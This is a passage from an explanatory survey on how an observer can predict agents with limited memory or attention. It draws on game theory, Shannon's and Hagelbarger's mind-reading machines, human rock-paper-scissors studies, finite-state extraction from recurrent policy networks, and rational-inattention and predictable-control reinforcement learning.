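The test on later rounds matters because a longer window always fits the counted rounds at least as well, even if the agent ignores the extra history. Each probability estimated from a record of $n$ rounds adds roughly $0.72/n$ bits to the average loss on new rounds. With 200 rounds, this adds about 0.01 bits for $k=1$, 0.06 for $k=2$ and 0.23 for $k=3$, although the approximation is poor when a history has come up only three times. Extending the window from two rounds to three therefore improves predictions only if the extra round removes more than about 0.17 bits of uncertainty.

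Some histories usually occur much more often than others. When two tit-for-tat players both open with cooperation, they cooperate forever, and three of the four one-round histories never occur. The observer's predictions will be perfect, but the observer can't tell from the record whether either player would retaliate. When a history is rare, using the estimate for a shorter one that has come up more often is safer.

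It can also be a mistake to stop lengthening the window as soon as the log loss stops falling. In the ten-step corridor, the log loss on the turn stays at 1 bit for every window of up to ten observations, then drops to zero at eleven. An observer who stopped at three would conclude that the agent turns at random.

### Playing against a short-memory agent

An observer who plays against the agent affects which histories come up. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) gives an algorithm for this situation. If the agent's rule depends on a bounded number of recent rounds, the algorithm's average reward is, with high probability, within a small margin of the best possible. Against any other agent, it gets nearly as much as a cautious player could guarantee. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) gives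 an algorithm with similar guarantees that needs only an upper limit on the agent's memory.

These are guarantees about reward, so the learner doesn't have to model how the opponent behaves after histories that good play never reaches. They must also account for experiments that can't be undone. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or plays grim trigger. The best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect forever for 5 points a round, and the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate forever for 3. The learner can only tell them apart by defecting once, but if the opponent is playing grim trigger, the learner can then earn at most 1 point in every later round. A guarantee must either exclude such opponents or compare the learner with the best it can still do after its experiments.

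An observer might worry that a short-memory model is useless when the other player has a longer memory. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that for some purposes it isn't. Suppose player X uses only the last round, $h$, and player Y uses the whole earlier history, $H$, as well. The probability of their next pair of moves, $x$ and $y$, given the last round is

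$$P(x,y \mid h) = P(x \mid h) \sum_H P(H \mid h)\, P(y \mid h,H)$$

The sum averages Y's behaviour over everything that might have happened before the last round, which gives a rule for Y that depends only on that round. Replacing Y's real rule with this one leaves both players' long-run scores unchanged.

For example, suppose X plays tit for tat while Y repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects once. Y needs more than one round of memory, because after mutual cooperation it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. The replacement rule defects with probability one half after mutual cooperation and otherwise cooperates. Both players average 2.75 points a round under either rule.

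The result holds only if the players repeat the same game indefinitely, X's rule stays fixed, and the scores are long-run averages. The replacement also depends on X, so a long-memory player who meets several opponents may need a different replacement for each. Matching the scores is also easier than predicting the moves. An observer who knows Y's cycle can predict every move, but one who uses the replacement has 1 bit of uncertainty after every mutual cooperation, an average of half a bit per round.

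### Machines that guessed people's choices

People who try to choose at random often produce patterns. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes how the psychologist Louis Goodfellow found such patterns in 1937, when a radio show asked its listeners to receive random sequences by telepathy. In a follow-up survey, Goodfellow asked people to invent five coin tosses, and 78 per cent began with heads. An observer who knew this would have 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the first toss, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

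The listeners' later guesses depended on their earlier ones. If H stands for whichever option a listener picked first, the most common sequence was HHTHT, which listeners sent in almost thirty times as often as five identical guesses. People need some memory of their earlier choices to keep a sequence balanced, so here memory probably makes them easier to predict.

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines to exploit such patterns in matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. David Hagelbarger described his machine in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), and suggested that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry.

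*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how Hagelbarger's machine chose its plays. Before each play, the machine checked whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each of the eight possible situations, a counter between −3 and +3 recorded whether repeating or changing would have won in the past. If the machine had won the last two plays in that situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of the two, it followed the counter three times out of four, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

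Hagelbarger reported that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3 per cent. A lead of that size over so many plays is very unlikely to be luck. However, an observer who gave each of the machine's guesses a 53.3 per cent chance of being right would have an average log loss of 0.997 bits, barely below the 1 bit for pure guessing. People's choices were probably somewhat more regular than this, because the machine played some rounds at random.

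Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built what his memo called "a somewhat simplified model" of Hagelbarger's machine (quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*). It used eight similar situations but described them from the human player's side. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the full list. For example, when the player has won, switched sides and then lost, the machine looks up what the player did the last two times this happened. If the player switched again both times, it predicts another switch. If the two occasions differed, it chooses at random.

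The machine remembers two choices in each of eight situations, which takes 16 bits. A South China Morning Post review of Poundstone's book gives the same figure and says the machine "beat all comers". Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) mentions one exception, Shannon himself. Such claims are hard to weigh without a count of plays. But someone who knew the design and could keep track of the 16 bits would know when the machine was about to bet on a pattern, and which way it would bet.

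The machines also played each other, and Hagelbarger wrote that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues simulated ten games between them, Shannon's machine led by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 after 100 plays and had won every game by the 200th play. The games were much closer early on, when neither machine had much in its memory, and Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of the ten after 50 plays.

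Breazu and colleagues then wrote a program without the 1950s limit on memory. It looks for the longest run of recent plays that has occurred before and predicts what tended to follow. After 200 plays, it led Hagelbarger's machine by an average of 112.6 to 87.4 and Shannon's by 113.7 to 86.3. In 2,000 predictions against Shannon's machine, it used matches of three or four plays 998 times and matches of five only 12 times, because longer runs rarely recurred in games this short. It had to guess 191 times.

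Plays before the last two help to predict Shannon's machine. The machine uses only the last two plays to determine which of its eight situations it is in, but what it has stored for that situation may come from dozens of plays ago.

A longer window also takes longer to fill. Satat's *Mind Reader* extended Shannon's scheme to cover more plays. Remembering $m$ plays requires $2^{2m+1}$ situations, which is eight for Shannon's $m=1$ and 128 for $m=3$. The program combined 26 predictors with different windows and gave more weight to the ones that had done well. Against a simulated player that chose at random, it was wrong half the time and no predictor stood out. The game ended when one side reached 500 points, which took 997 of a possible 999 plays.

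People lost to these machines because their choices partly depended on recent plays. This doesn't show that they remembered only those plays, since a player who remembered the entire game could still have a habit of switching after a loss.

### Which patterns people notice

Researchers have used rock, paper, scissors to test which regularities people can detect. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul paired people with computer opponents that followed fixed patterns. People readily exploited simple transitions, such as an opponent always playing rock after paper, but had trouble with more complex dependencies.

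People have similar trouble with their own habits. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had people play 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different regularity in the player's moves. To avoid losing, players had to work out how they were being predictable and stop. They managed this against the programs that exploited the simplest regularities, but the programs that tracked more complex ones kept winning. This suggests that the habits most worth an observer's attention in a long series are the ones too complicated for the player to notice.

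The limit may not be entirely cognitive. Each round has nine possible outcomes, so a pattern that depends on both players' last two moves has 81 possible histories. In 300 rounds, each history comes up fewer than four times on average. Even a player who remembered every round would have little evidence for such a pattern.

*Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* (2025) used an agent built on a large language model to try to locate the difficulty. The agent proposes explanations of its opponent's play and tests them, and it succeeded and failed against much the same opponents as people did. It beat most of the opponents when the researchers described their strategies to it, which suggests that its main difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. This is less certain for people, who may fail against the same opponents for different reasons.

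People also fall into patterns when they play against each other. In *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Brockbank and Vul had 58 pairs play 300 rounds. Players exploited their opponents' regularities, but far less than they could have. In *Rock-paper-scissors play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) recorded pairs over 100 rounds and found that some players tended to keep their move after a win and change it after a loss, some did the reverse, and others ignored the last result. The first two patterns need the same amount of memory, so an observer who knew only how much a player could remember couldn't tell which of the two the player tended to follow.

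### The forgetful poacher

Counting treats each history separately. The observer can instead assume that the agent does the best it can with what it remembers, and then work out how it would behave after histories that have never come up. Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, did this for a game between a poacher and a ranger.

In each round, the ranger and the poacher each pick one of several sites. Both know the probability that a rhino is at each site. The poacher scores 1 for catching a rhino, loses 1 for running into the ranger, and otherwise scores 0. The simulated poacher keeps a tally of up to $M$ of the ranger's visits. Once the tally is full, it removes a random visit for each new one it adds. It goes to the site with the highest expected score, assuming the ranger will visit sites at the frequencies in the tally.

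With four sites, such a poacher has 60 possible memory states when $M=2$ and over 18 million when $M=100$. It follows the same rule in both cases, so an observer only has to estimate $M$. Learning what the poacher does in each state separately would be impossible when $M=100$.

The size of $M$ changes which sites the poacher prefers. Suppose the chances of a rhino at the four sites are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With Liu and Halpern's payoffs, the game has one Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In it, the poacher visits the sites about 31, 26, 23 and 20 per cent of the time. It goes most often to the site where a rhino is least likely because the ranger concentrates on the others. In Liu and Halpern's simulations, a poacher with room for 1,000 visits came close to equilibrium play. With room for 10, it was much closer to visiting sites in proportion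 to the chance of a rhino, which would be 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching and have often treated it as irrational.

Liu and Halpern attribute the shift to noise in a small tally. When the ranger plays the equilibrium strategy, all four sites are equally good, so even a small error in the tally makes one look best. If two sites seem equally under-guarded, the one with more rhinos looks better. Smaller tallies have larger errors, so this happens more often with them.

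A small memory did not hurt the simulated poachers when the ranger's strategy was fixed, and it was often an advantage against a ranger who adapted. A poacher with a large memory tends to return to the same site, and an adaptive ranger learns to meet it there. Counting each capture twice, so that the poacher avoids the site where it was caught for longer, also helped. This raised the average score of a poacher that could remember 1,000 visits from 0.098 to 0.165.

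To compare the model with people, Liu and Halpern had 94 participants play the poacher in two games of 100 rounds each. They treated the last 25 rounds as each person's settled strategy and sorted the results into three groups. The first group visited every site equally often or stayed at one site, perhaps to finish quickly and collect the fee. The second group matched probabilities, and the model that best reproduced this group's choices was a poacher with $M=2$ that counted captures twice. The third group played as if the ranger were a probability matcher, and the closest model had $M=10$ and gave captures no extra weight.

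The fit is weaker for round-to-round choices. The table gives the proportion of rounds in which the poacher returned to the site it had just visited.

| Poacher | After being caught | After scoring 0 | After catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| $M=2$, captures count twice | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| $M=10$, captures count once | 43% | 85% | 92% |

As Liu and Halpern point out, both people and models were more likely to return after a success than after a capture. But the last result affected the models' behaviour far more than people's. In the simulations, the poacher with $M=2$ never returned after a capture, whereas people returned about a third of the time. An observer who treated the simulated result as a probability of zero would incur an infinite log loss the first time a person went back. The human figures are averages, so some individuals may have been closer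 to one of the models. Still, a model can reproduce how often people visit each site and yet predict poorly where they will go next.

### Reducing a trained network to a few states

An observer can sometimes look inside an artificial agent. A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of continuous numbers that change at every step, so it has too many possible memory states to list. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found a way to convert such networks into machines with a small number of separate states.

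They first run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each image. They then train two small networks to compress these records into strings of −1, 0 and 1 and to reconstruct the originals. They insert both into the original network, so that its memory and image features must pass through the strings. If its behaviour changes, they train it further to bring its action probabilities back towards the original's. Finally, they list every string that occurs, together with the action and the changes of state that follow, and merge states that always lead to the same behaviour. The result is a Moore machine, in which each state has one action and the next state depends on the current state and the observation.

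Koul and colleagues first tried this on artificial tasks where they already knew the smallest correct machine. They recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 settings. For each of six Atari games, they then applied the method to a network four times, with strings of different lengths.

| Game | States before merging | States after merging | Original score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
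| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The number of states in a machine does not directly measure its memory. The Pong machine needs at least three states because it has three actions, but Koul and colleagues found that each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state had been, so the network was reacting only to the current image. The Bowling machine had up to 33 states but only one observation, which means that it ignored the screen and carried out a fixed sequence of actions. An observer could predict its actions from the elapsed time alone. The Freeway network moved up at every step.

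The Bowling network could succeed without using its observations because Koul and colleagues used versions of the games with no randomness. The same sequence of actions would probably do worse if the game varied from one run to the next.

The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from situations that were rare in the recordings. For instance, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue. The original network pressed it, but the converted one waited until time ran out. This is the same problem as a sparse count, and it lowered the score considerably.

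A three-state machine can also sound simpler than it is. A neural network has to turn each image into one of about ten symbols before anyone can use the machine to predict the Pong player, and nothing in the machine shows what the symbols mean. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) raised a related objection, that the merging step can combine states that play different roles in the agent's behaviour. Its method simplifies the unmerged machine while preserving the points where the agent makes a real decision. An observer who can't see inside an agent can instead fit a very small recurrent network directly to its choices.

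### When forgetting makes an agent harder to predict

In the cases so far, a shorter memory has mostly left the observer with less to learn, but it can also make the agent's behaviour more random. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced an absent-minded driver whose route home has two identical junctions. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver cannot tell the junctions apart and, at the second, does not remember passing the first.

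A driver who remembers goes past the first junction, turns off at the second and gets 4. An observer can predict both decisions with certainty. The absent-minded driver must continue with the same probability, $p$, at both junctions. The expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is greatest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always turning off gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the driver does better by choosing at random with this probability. The observer now has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the driver's choice at each junction the driver reaches.

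Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver, once on the road, seems to have a reason to abandon this plan. Someone who continues with probability 2/3 will reach the second junction on two trips out of three, so a driver at a junction should think it is the first with probability 3/5. Maximizing the expected payoff from there, with the same $p$ at both junctions, gives a probability of continuing of 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that a decision at one junction can't change what the driver does at the other. If the probability of continuing at the other junction stays at 2/3, continuing and turning off have the same expected payoff, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. An observer who accepted the wrong argument would be just as uncertain about the driver's action, since 1/3 and 2/3 give the same entropy, but would think the driver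 was more likely to turn off than to continue, when the reverse is true.

The driver randomizes deliberately, but forgetting can also make an agent that never does this hard to predict. Suppose an agent in the corridor has seen a sign pointing right and is five steps from the junction. At each step, it has a 0.1 chance of forgetting the sign, and once it has forgotten, it always turns left. It still remembers the sign at the junction with probability $0.9^5$, so it turns right 59 per cent of the time. An observer who also saw the sign has 0.976 bits of uncertainty about the turn.

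| Chance of forgetting at each step | Turns right after a right sign | Uncertainty of an observer who saw the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.28 bits |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0.77 bits |
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.976 bits |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.65 bits |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.20 bits |
| 1 | 0% | 0 bits |

Agents that never forget and agents that always forget are both perfectly predictable, but agents that sometimes forget are not, because the observer doesn't know whether they have forgotten on a given run. If this agent always forgot after exactly three steps, the observer would be certain that it would turn left. Predictability therefore need not rise or fall steadily with memory.

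For an observer who never saw the sign, the uncertainty only falls as the agent forgets more, without rising first. It is 1 bit if the agent never forgets. At a forgetting rate of 0.1, the agent turns right on only 30 per cent of all runs, so the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. It eventually falls to zero.

The result also depends on what the agent does after forgetting. If it guessed instead of turning left, an observer who saw the sign would find the turn steadily harder to predict as forgetting increased, with uncertainty reaching 1 bit for an agent that always forgets. It helps to find out what an agent does after forgetting before using a figure for how fast it forgets, which an observer may have to infer from its behaviour.

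Liu and Halpern's poacher follows the same pattern as the agent that turns left. If the poacher has room to remember only one visit, it always replaces the old visit with the latest one. An observer who knows the poacher's rule and has watched every round therefore knows exactly what is in its memory and, ties aside, where it will go. If it has room for 1,000 visits in a game of 1,000 rounds, it drops nothing before its last move, so the observer can again reconstruct the tally. If it has room for ten, it drops visits at random from the eleventh round on, so the observer can only estimate which ones are left.

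## Predicting agents that economise on information

The tick, the headset pedestrian and the forgetful poacher can't overcome their limits, but many agents could see or remember more with some effort. A commuter could check the traffic every morning before choosing a route, but checking takes time, and on most mornings the usual road is the best one. To predict such an agent, an observer has to work out when information is worth the effort of getting it.

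### The price of information

The economist Christopher Sims built a theory on this idea in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). He assumed that people can process only a limited amount of information, measured as mutual information, and that they use this capacity where it helps most. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) works out what these assumptions imply for a choice among a few options.

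Psychologists use a closely related theory called policy compression. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, define an agent's policy complexity as the mutual information between the state of the world and the agent's action:

$$I(A;S) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

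The agent chooses its policy to maximize $\beta V - I(A;S)$, where $V$ is its average reward. It keeps using more information until one more nat would raise $V$ by only $1/\beta$.

The best policy follows in two steps. First hold $P(a)$ fixed. The agent can then treat each state separately and maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\beta\, Q(s,a) - \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}\right] = \ln Z(s) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{P(\cdot)\,e^{\beta Q(s,\cdot)}}{Z(s)}\right)$$

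where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $Z(s) = \sum_a P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(s)$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

The second step is to set $P(a)$ to how often the agent takes each action across all states, $P(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two equations until neither changes the answer.

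The factor $e^{\beta Q}$ comes from ordinary softmax choice and gives more weight to actions with higher value in the current state. The factor $P(a)$ gives more weight to actions the agent takes often, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If two actions have the same value, softmax makes them equally likely, but this rule makes their probabilities proportional to how often the agent takes each action overall. Suppose an agent presses one key three times as often as another, and both have the same value now. An observer who knows this should expect the usual key three times out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which key the agent will press, compared with 1 bit under softmax.

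### One price in two worlds

The world is in one of two states, and the agent earns 1 point for choosing the action that matches the state and nothing otherwise. In a balanced world, where the two states are equally likely, the agent takes both actions equally often by symmetry, so the rule reduces to softmax. At $\beta = 1$, the agent matches the state with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73 per cent, and an observer who sees the state still has 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the action.

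In a lopsided world, one state comes up 90 per cent of the time. Always taking the common action already earns 0.9 points on average, so information about the state can add at most 0.1. The agent leaves the other action unused as long as

$$0.9\,e^{-\beta} + 0.1\,e^{\beta} \le 1$$

which holds for every $\beta$ from zero up to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An agent with $\beta = 1$ therefore always takes the common action, and every observer who knows this can predict it perfectly. The same price of information produces noise in one world and a fixed habit in the other.

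| $\beta$ | Balanced world: matches the state | Uncertainty of an observer who sees the state | Lopsided world: takes the common action | Uncertainty of an observer who sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 bits | 94% | 0.13 bits |
| 5 | 99% | 0.06 bits | 91% | 0.04 bits |

As $\beta$ rises, using information is penalised less. For an observer who sees the state, this steadily makes the agent easier to predict in the balanced world, but at first makes it harder to predict in the lopsided one. There, the agent starts to respond to the rare state once $\beta$ passes 2.2, but at $\beta = 3$ it still gets that state right only 55 per cent of the time. The observer's uncertainty peaks at about 0.13 bits and then falls. For a similar reason, the agent that sometimes forgot the sign in the corridor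 was hardest to predict in the middle of its range.

An observer who uses ordinary softmax would fail to predict the habit. Suppose the observer watches the agent in the balanced world, correctly estimates $\beta = 1$, and then predicts the agent's actions in the lopsided world. Softmax again gives the matching action a probability of 73 per cent in both states. The observer's average log loss is 0.60 bits, compared with zero for an observer who uses the full rule.

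Predictions also depend on whether the agent faces a fixed penalty per bit of information or a fixed limit on capacity. At $\beta = 1$ in the balanced world, the agent uses 0.16 bits of information per choice. If it could use up to that much in the lopsided world without penalty, it would match the state about 94 per cent of the time instead of settling into a habit. An observer who sees the state would then have 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the agent's choice. Observing an agent in a single task can't show which kind of limit it has.

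### How far people follow the rule

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. In each task, participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press. They usually had two seconds to respond. Each task had a control condition and a condition designed to encourage compression. The effect sizes below are average differences divided by the spread of those differences between people. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

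In the first task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they tended to press the correct key for the common image, although both wrong keys had the same payoff. The effects were small, at 0.25 for one rarer image and 0.15 for the other.

The second task tested the tie-breaking rule more directly. One key was right for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that was always right. On those two images, people preferred the shared key, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34, whereas ordinary softmax predicts no preference. Part of this result may have a simpler explanation, since anyone who tries the key that worked on the last image will find the shared key first and has no reason to look for another.

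People were also far from the theoretical optimum in this task. Always pressing the shared key would have earned full reward with a policy complexity of zero, so an agent that economises on information at all should end up doing that. People's policy complexity was lower than in the control condition, but the effect size was only 0.20. Some of the gap probably arose because people first had to learn which key was shared. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that most people's behaviour in their tasks fell short of the best trade-off between reward and complexity, and that other habits may have contributed to the repetition.

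In the third task, a one-second deadline lowered policy complexity and reward, with effect sizes of about 0.5. The theory predicts which mistakes should become more common. Two of the three images had the same correct key, and under time pressure people pressed that key more often for the third image, where it was wrong. They did not press the less common key more often for those two images. An observer who treated time pressure as general noise would have expected more of both mistakes.

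People with more complex policies also took longer to respond. The correlation between complexity and response time was between 0.51 and 0.67 in every condition of the three tasks, whereas the two competing models that Lai and Gershman simulated predicted a negative correlation. Lai and Gershman explain the positive correlation by supposing that the brain reads out each action from a compressed code at a constant rate, so an action that needs more bits takes longer.

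They expected habits to have more influence when people have more images to learn, because each image gets a smaller share of a fixed capacity. To check this, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned image sets of different sizes. Mistakes favoured the commonly correct key at every set size. This bias grew slightly but unevenly with larger sets, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

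People's policy complexity was moderately consistent across tasks, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.57, so measuring a person in one task gives an observer some guide to the next. Lai and Gershman could not tell whether the consistency reflects a capacity that people can't exceed or the amount of effort they chose to make.

In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) showed participants six images and gave them seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one image and lost 0.18 for the others. The seventh earned 0.2 whatever the image, so participants could safely press it out of habit. The deadline for each response was half a second, one second or two seconds. Liu and Gershman preregistered their main analyses and recruited 101 people, but excluded 26 who had missed too many deadlines, so the people most affected by time pressure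 may be missing from the results.

With shorter deadlines, the remaining 75 participants had less complex policies, earned less, and pressed the safe key more often, as the theory predicts. Each extra bit of policy complexity was associated with about 0.27 seconds of extra response time. Participants also used fewer different keys when they had less time. This suggests that people save effort partly by not considering some actions, which would also shorten the observer's list of possible actions.

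But 13 of the 75 participants did not fit the theory. They used six or seven keys, largely regardless of the image, and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. An observer who knew only that their policy complexity was low would have predicted the safe key and often been wrong. Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants had not accurately learned the rewards for each key.

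### Learning when to pay attention

In these tasks, each choice stands alone. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to tasks where one action leads to the next state. (This Sims is a cognitive scientist, not the economist.) Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, modifies a standard learning method called SARSA, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. MI-SARSA also tracks how often the agent has taken each action overall, $p(a)$, and subtracts a cost from every reward:

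$$\hat r = r - c\,\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln p(a)\big]$$

A higher $c$ penalises the use of information more heavily, so it has the opposite effect to a higher $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. The agent receives less reward for an action that is more likely in the current state than it is overall. It then updates its value estimates with this reduced reward and chooses its next action by softmax.

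Wu and Sims ran simulations in two small gridworlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid with holes, earning 10 points at the goal and losing 10 if it falls into a hole. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a 4 by 12 grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points if it steps off. In both, it loses 1 point for every step. Wu and Sims varied the information penalty from 0 to 5 and, at each value, trained the agent with 50 random seeds for 1,000 episodes each. Agents with less complex policies earned fewer points in both gridworlds.

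Wu and Sims also report that simpler policies varied more between seeds, which they link to more spread-out action probabilities. According to their Cliff Walking caption, however, variance was greater at higher complexity, so the pattern is uncertain in that task. The Frozen Lake result is still a reason not to assume that a simpler policy is more predictable, since MI-SARSA does not penalise choosing at random in every state.

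The same penalty on information also predicts reaction times. Wu and Sims assume that the time to choose in a state grows with the divergence between the agent's policy there and its overall habits. As the penalty increases, predicted times fall to a baseline in most of the grid but stay high near the holes and along the narrow path above the cliff, where acting out of habit would be dangerous. Wu and Sims chose the scale of these times arbitrarily and have not compared them with human data.

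They also changed the map every 100 episodes, for a total of 20 maps. Agents with a small penalty for using information did much worse immediately after a change, while those with a large penalty were less affected but ended up with lower returns on each map. Under the largest penalties, some agents did better just after a change than just before it. Wu and Sims caution that this may only show that the agents were still learning when the map changed. An agent that largely ignores detail might therefore be easier to predict across changing environments, provided it has settled into a habit.

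### Agents rewarded for being predictable

An agent that moves around can also save information by going where it needs less. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, designed an agent to exploit this. One neural network, $\phi$, turns each state $s$ into a compact representation $z$, and a second, $m$, predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The agent receives

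$$\tilde r = r + \lambda\,\big[\ln m(z' \mid z, a) - \ln \phi(z' \mid s')\big]$$

where a prime marks the next time step and $\lambda$ is the price of information. On average, the bracket is minus the amount of information that the new observation adds to what the agent had predicted. The agent pays only for what it did not see coming, so it can save by learning to predict better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

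In a simulated driving task, agents with a tighter limit on information overtook fewer cars. In a second task, where agents had to stay in lane, those with a tighter limit left a larger gap to the car in front. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and they avoided needing these extra bits by keeping more than 30 metres away.

The method also scored higher than earlier methods that used the same amount of information. On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, it scored 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative and about 530 for the others. When the researchers randomly withheld observations, its agents could continue by using their own predictions, and they kept more of their reward than the alternatives did. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return such an agent can lose by acting without observations, $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$,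 where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the information used in an episode. At 0.3 bits per observation, $C$ reaches 2 nats after about ten steps, and the limit then equals $R_{\max}$, so it no longer rules out losing the entire return. For longer tasks, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

The agent receives its bonus for being predictable to its own model, which uses representations that an outside observer lacks. Eysenbach and colleagues expect its behaviour to be easier for others to model too, and the driving results make this plausible. However, their main experiments measured reward and robustness rather than how well an outsider could predict the agent. Later methods have changed what the agent must make predictable, and this affects which observer benefits.

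In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for actions that are predictable from its own recent actions. This should help an observer predict the agent when they can see what it does but not what it is responding to. One version learns the predictor during training, and the other uses LZ4, a file-compression program. The agent with the learned predictor got the most reward per bit in five of eight simulated movement tasks, and the LZ4 agent did in the other three. The agent with the learned predictor did this partly by holding some joints still and switching others between two extremes. In the hopping, running and walking tasks, however, it got only about three-quarters as much reward as the LZ4 agent.

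Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalize uncertainty about the agent's next state, which is closer to what another driver needs to know. On a simulated highway, their agents slowed from an average speed of 5.62 to 5.05 and stopped overtaking. They received less reward per time step but lasted longer before the episode ended, so their total reward was slightly higher. At a roundabout, they instead kept a constant high speed to leave the hardest place to predict as soon as possible, so an observer who expected predictable agents to be cautious would have been wrong there.

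The penalty these agents train on measures only the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so it leaves out randomness in the agent's own choices. In a deterministic environment, an agent could choose at random and receive no penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that minimizes this penalty also minimizes the full uncertainty, but their proof doesn't cover policies that are still partly random.

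*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that Robust Predictable Control lets the agent use too little information about the state, which hurts its performance. In the proposed method, the agent can use the state freely but is penalised for variation in its actions that the states do not explain. In terms of the entropy identity, policy compression reduces $I(A;S)$, while this method reduces something close to $H(A \mid S)$. The paper reports more regular movements and better robustness than earlier methods on simulated walking and running tasks. However, the method's predictor sees the states both before and after each action, so it can partly work out the action from its effect, which someone forecasting the action cannot do.

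### Planning with a simplified map

People can also save effort by simplifying the problem before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had participants navigate mazes with several obstacles and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their model selects a simplified map of the maze by weighing how well a plan made on that map would work in the real maze against a penalty for each obstacle included. Participants reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model included in its map.

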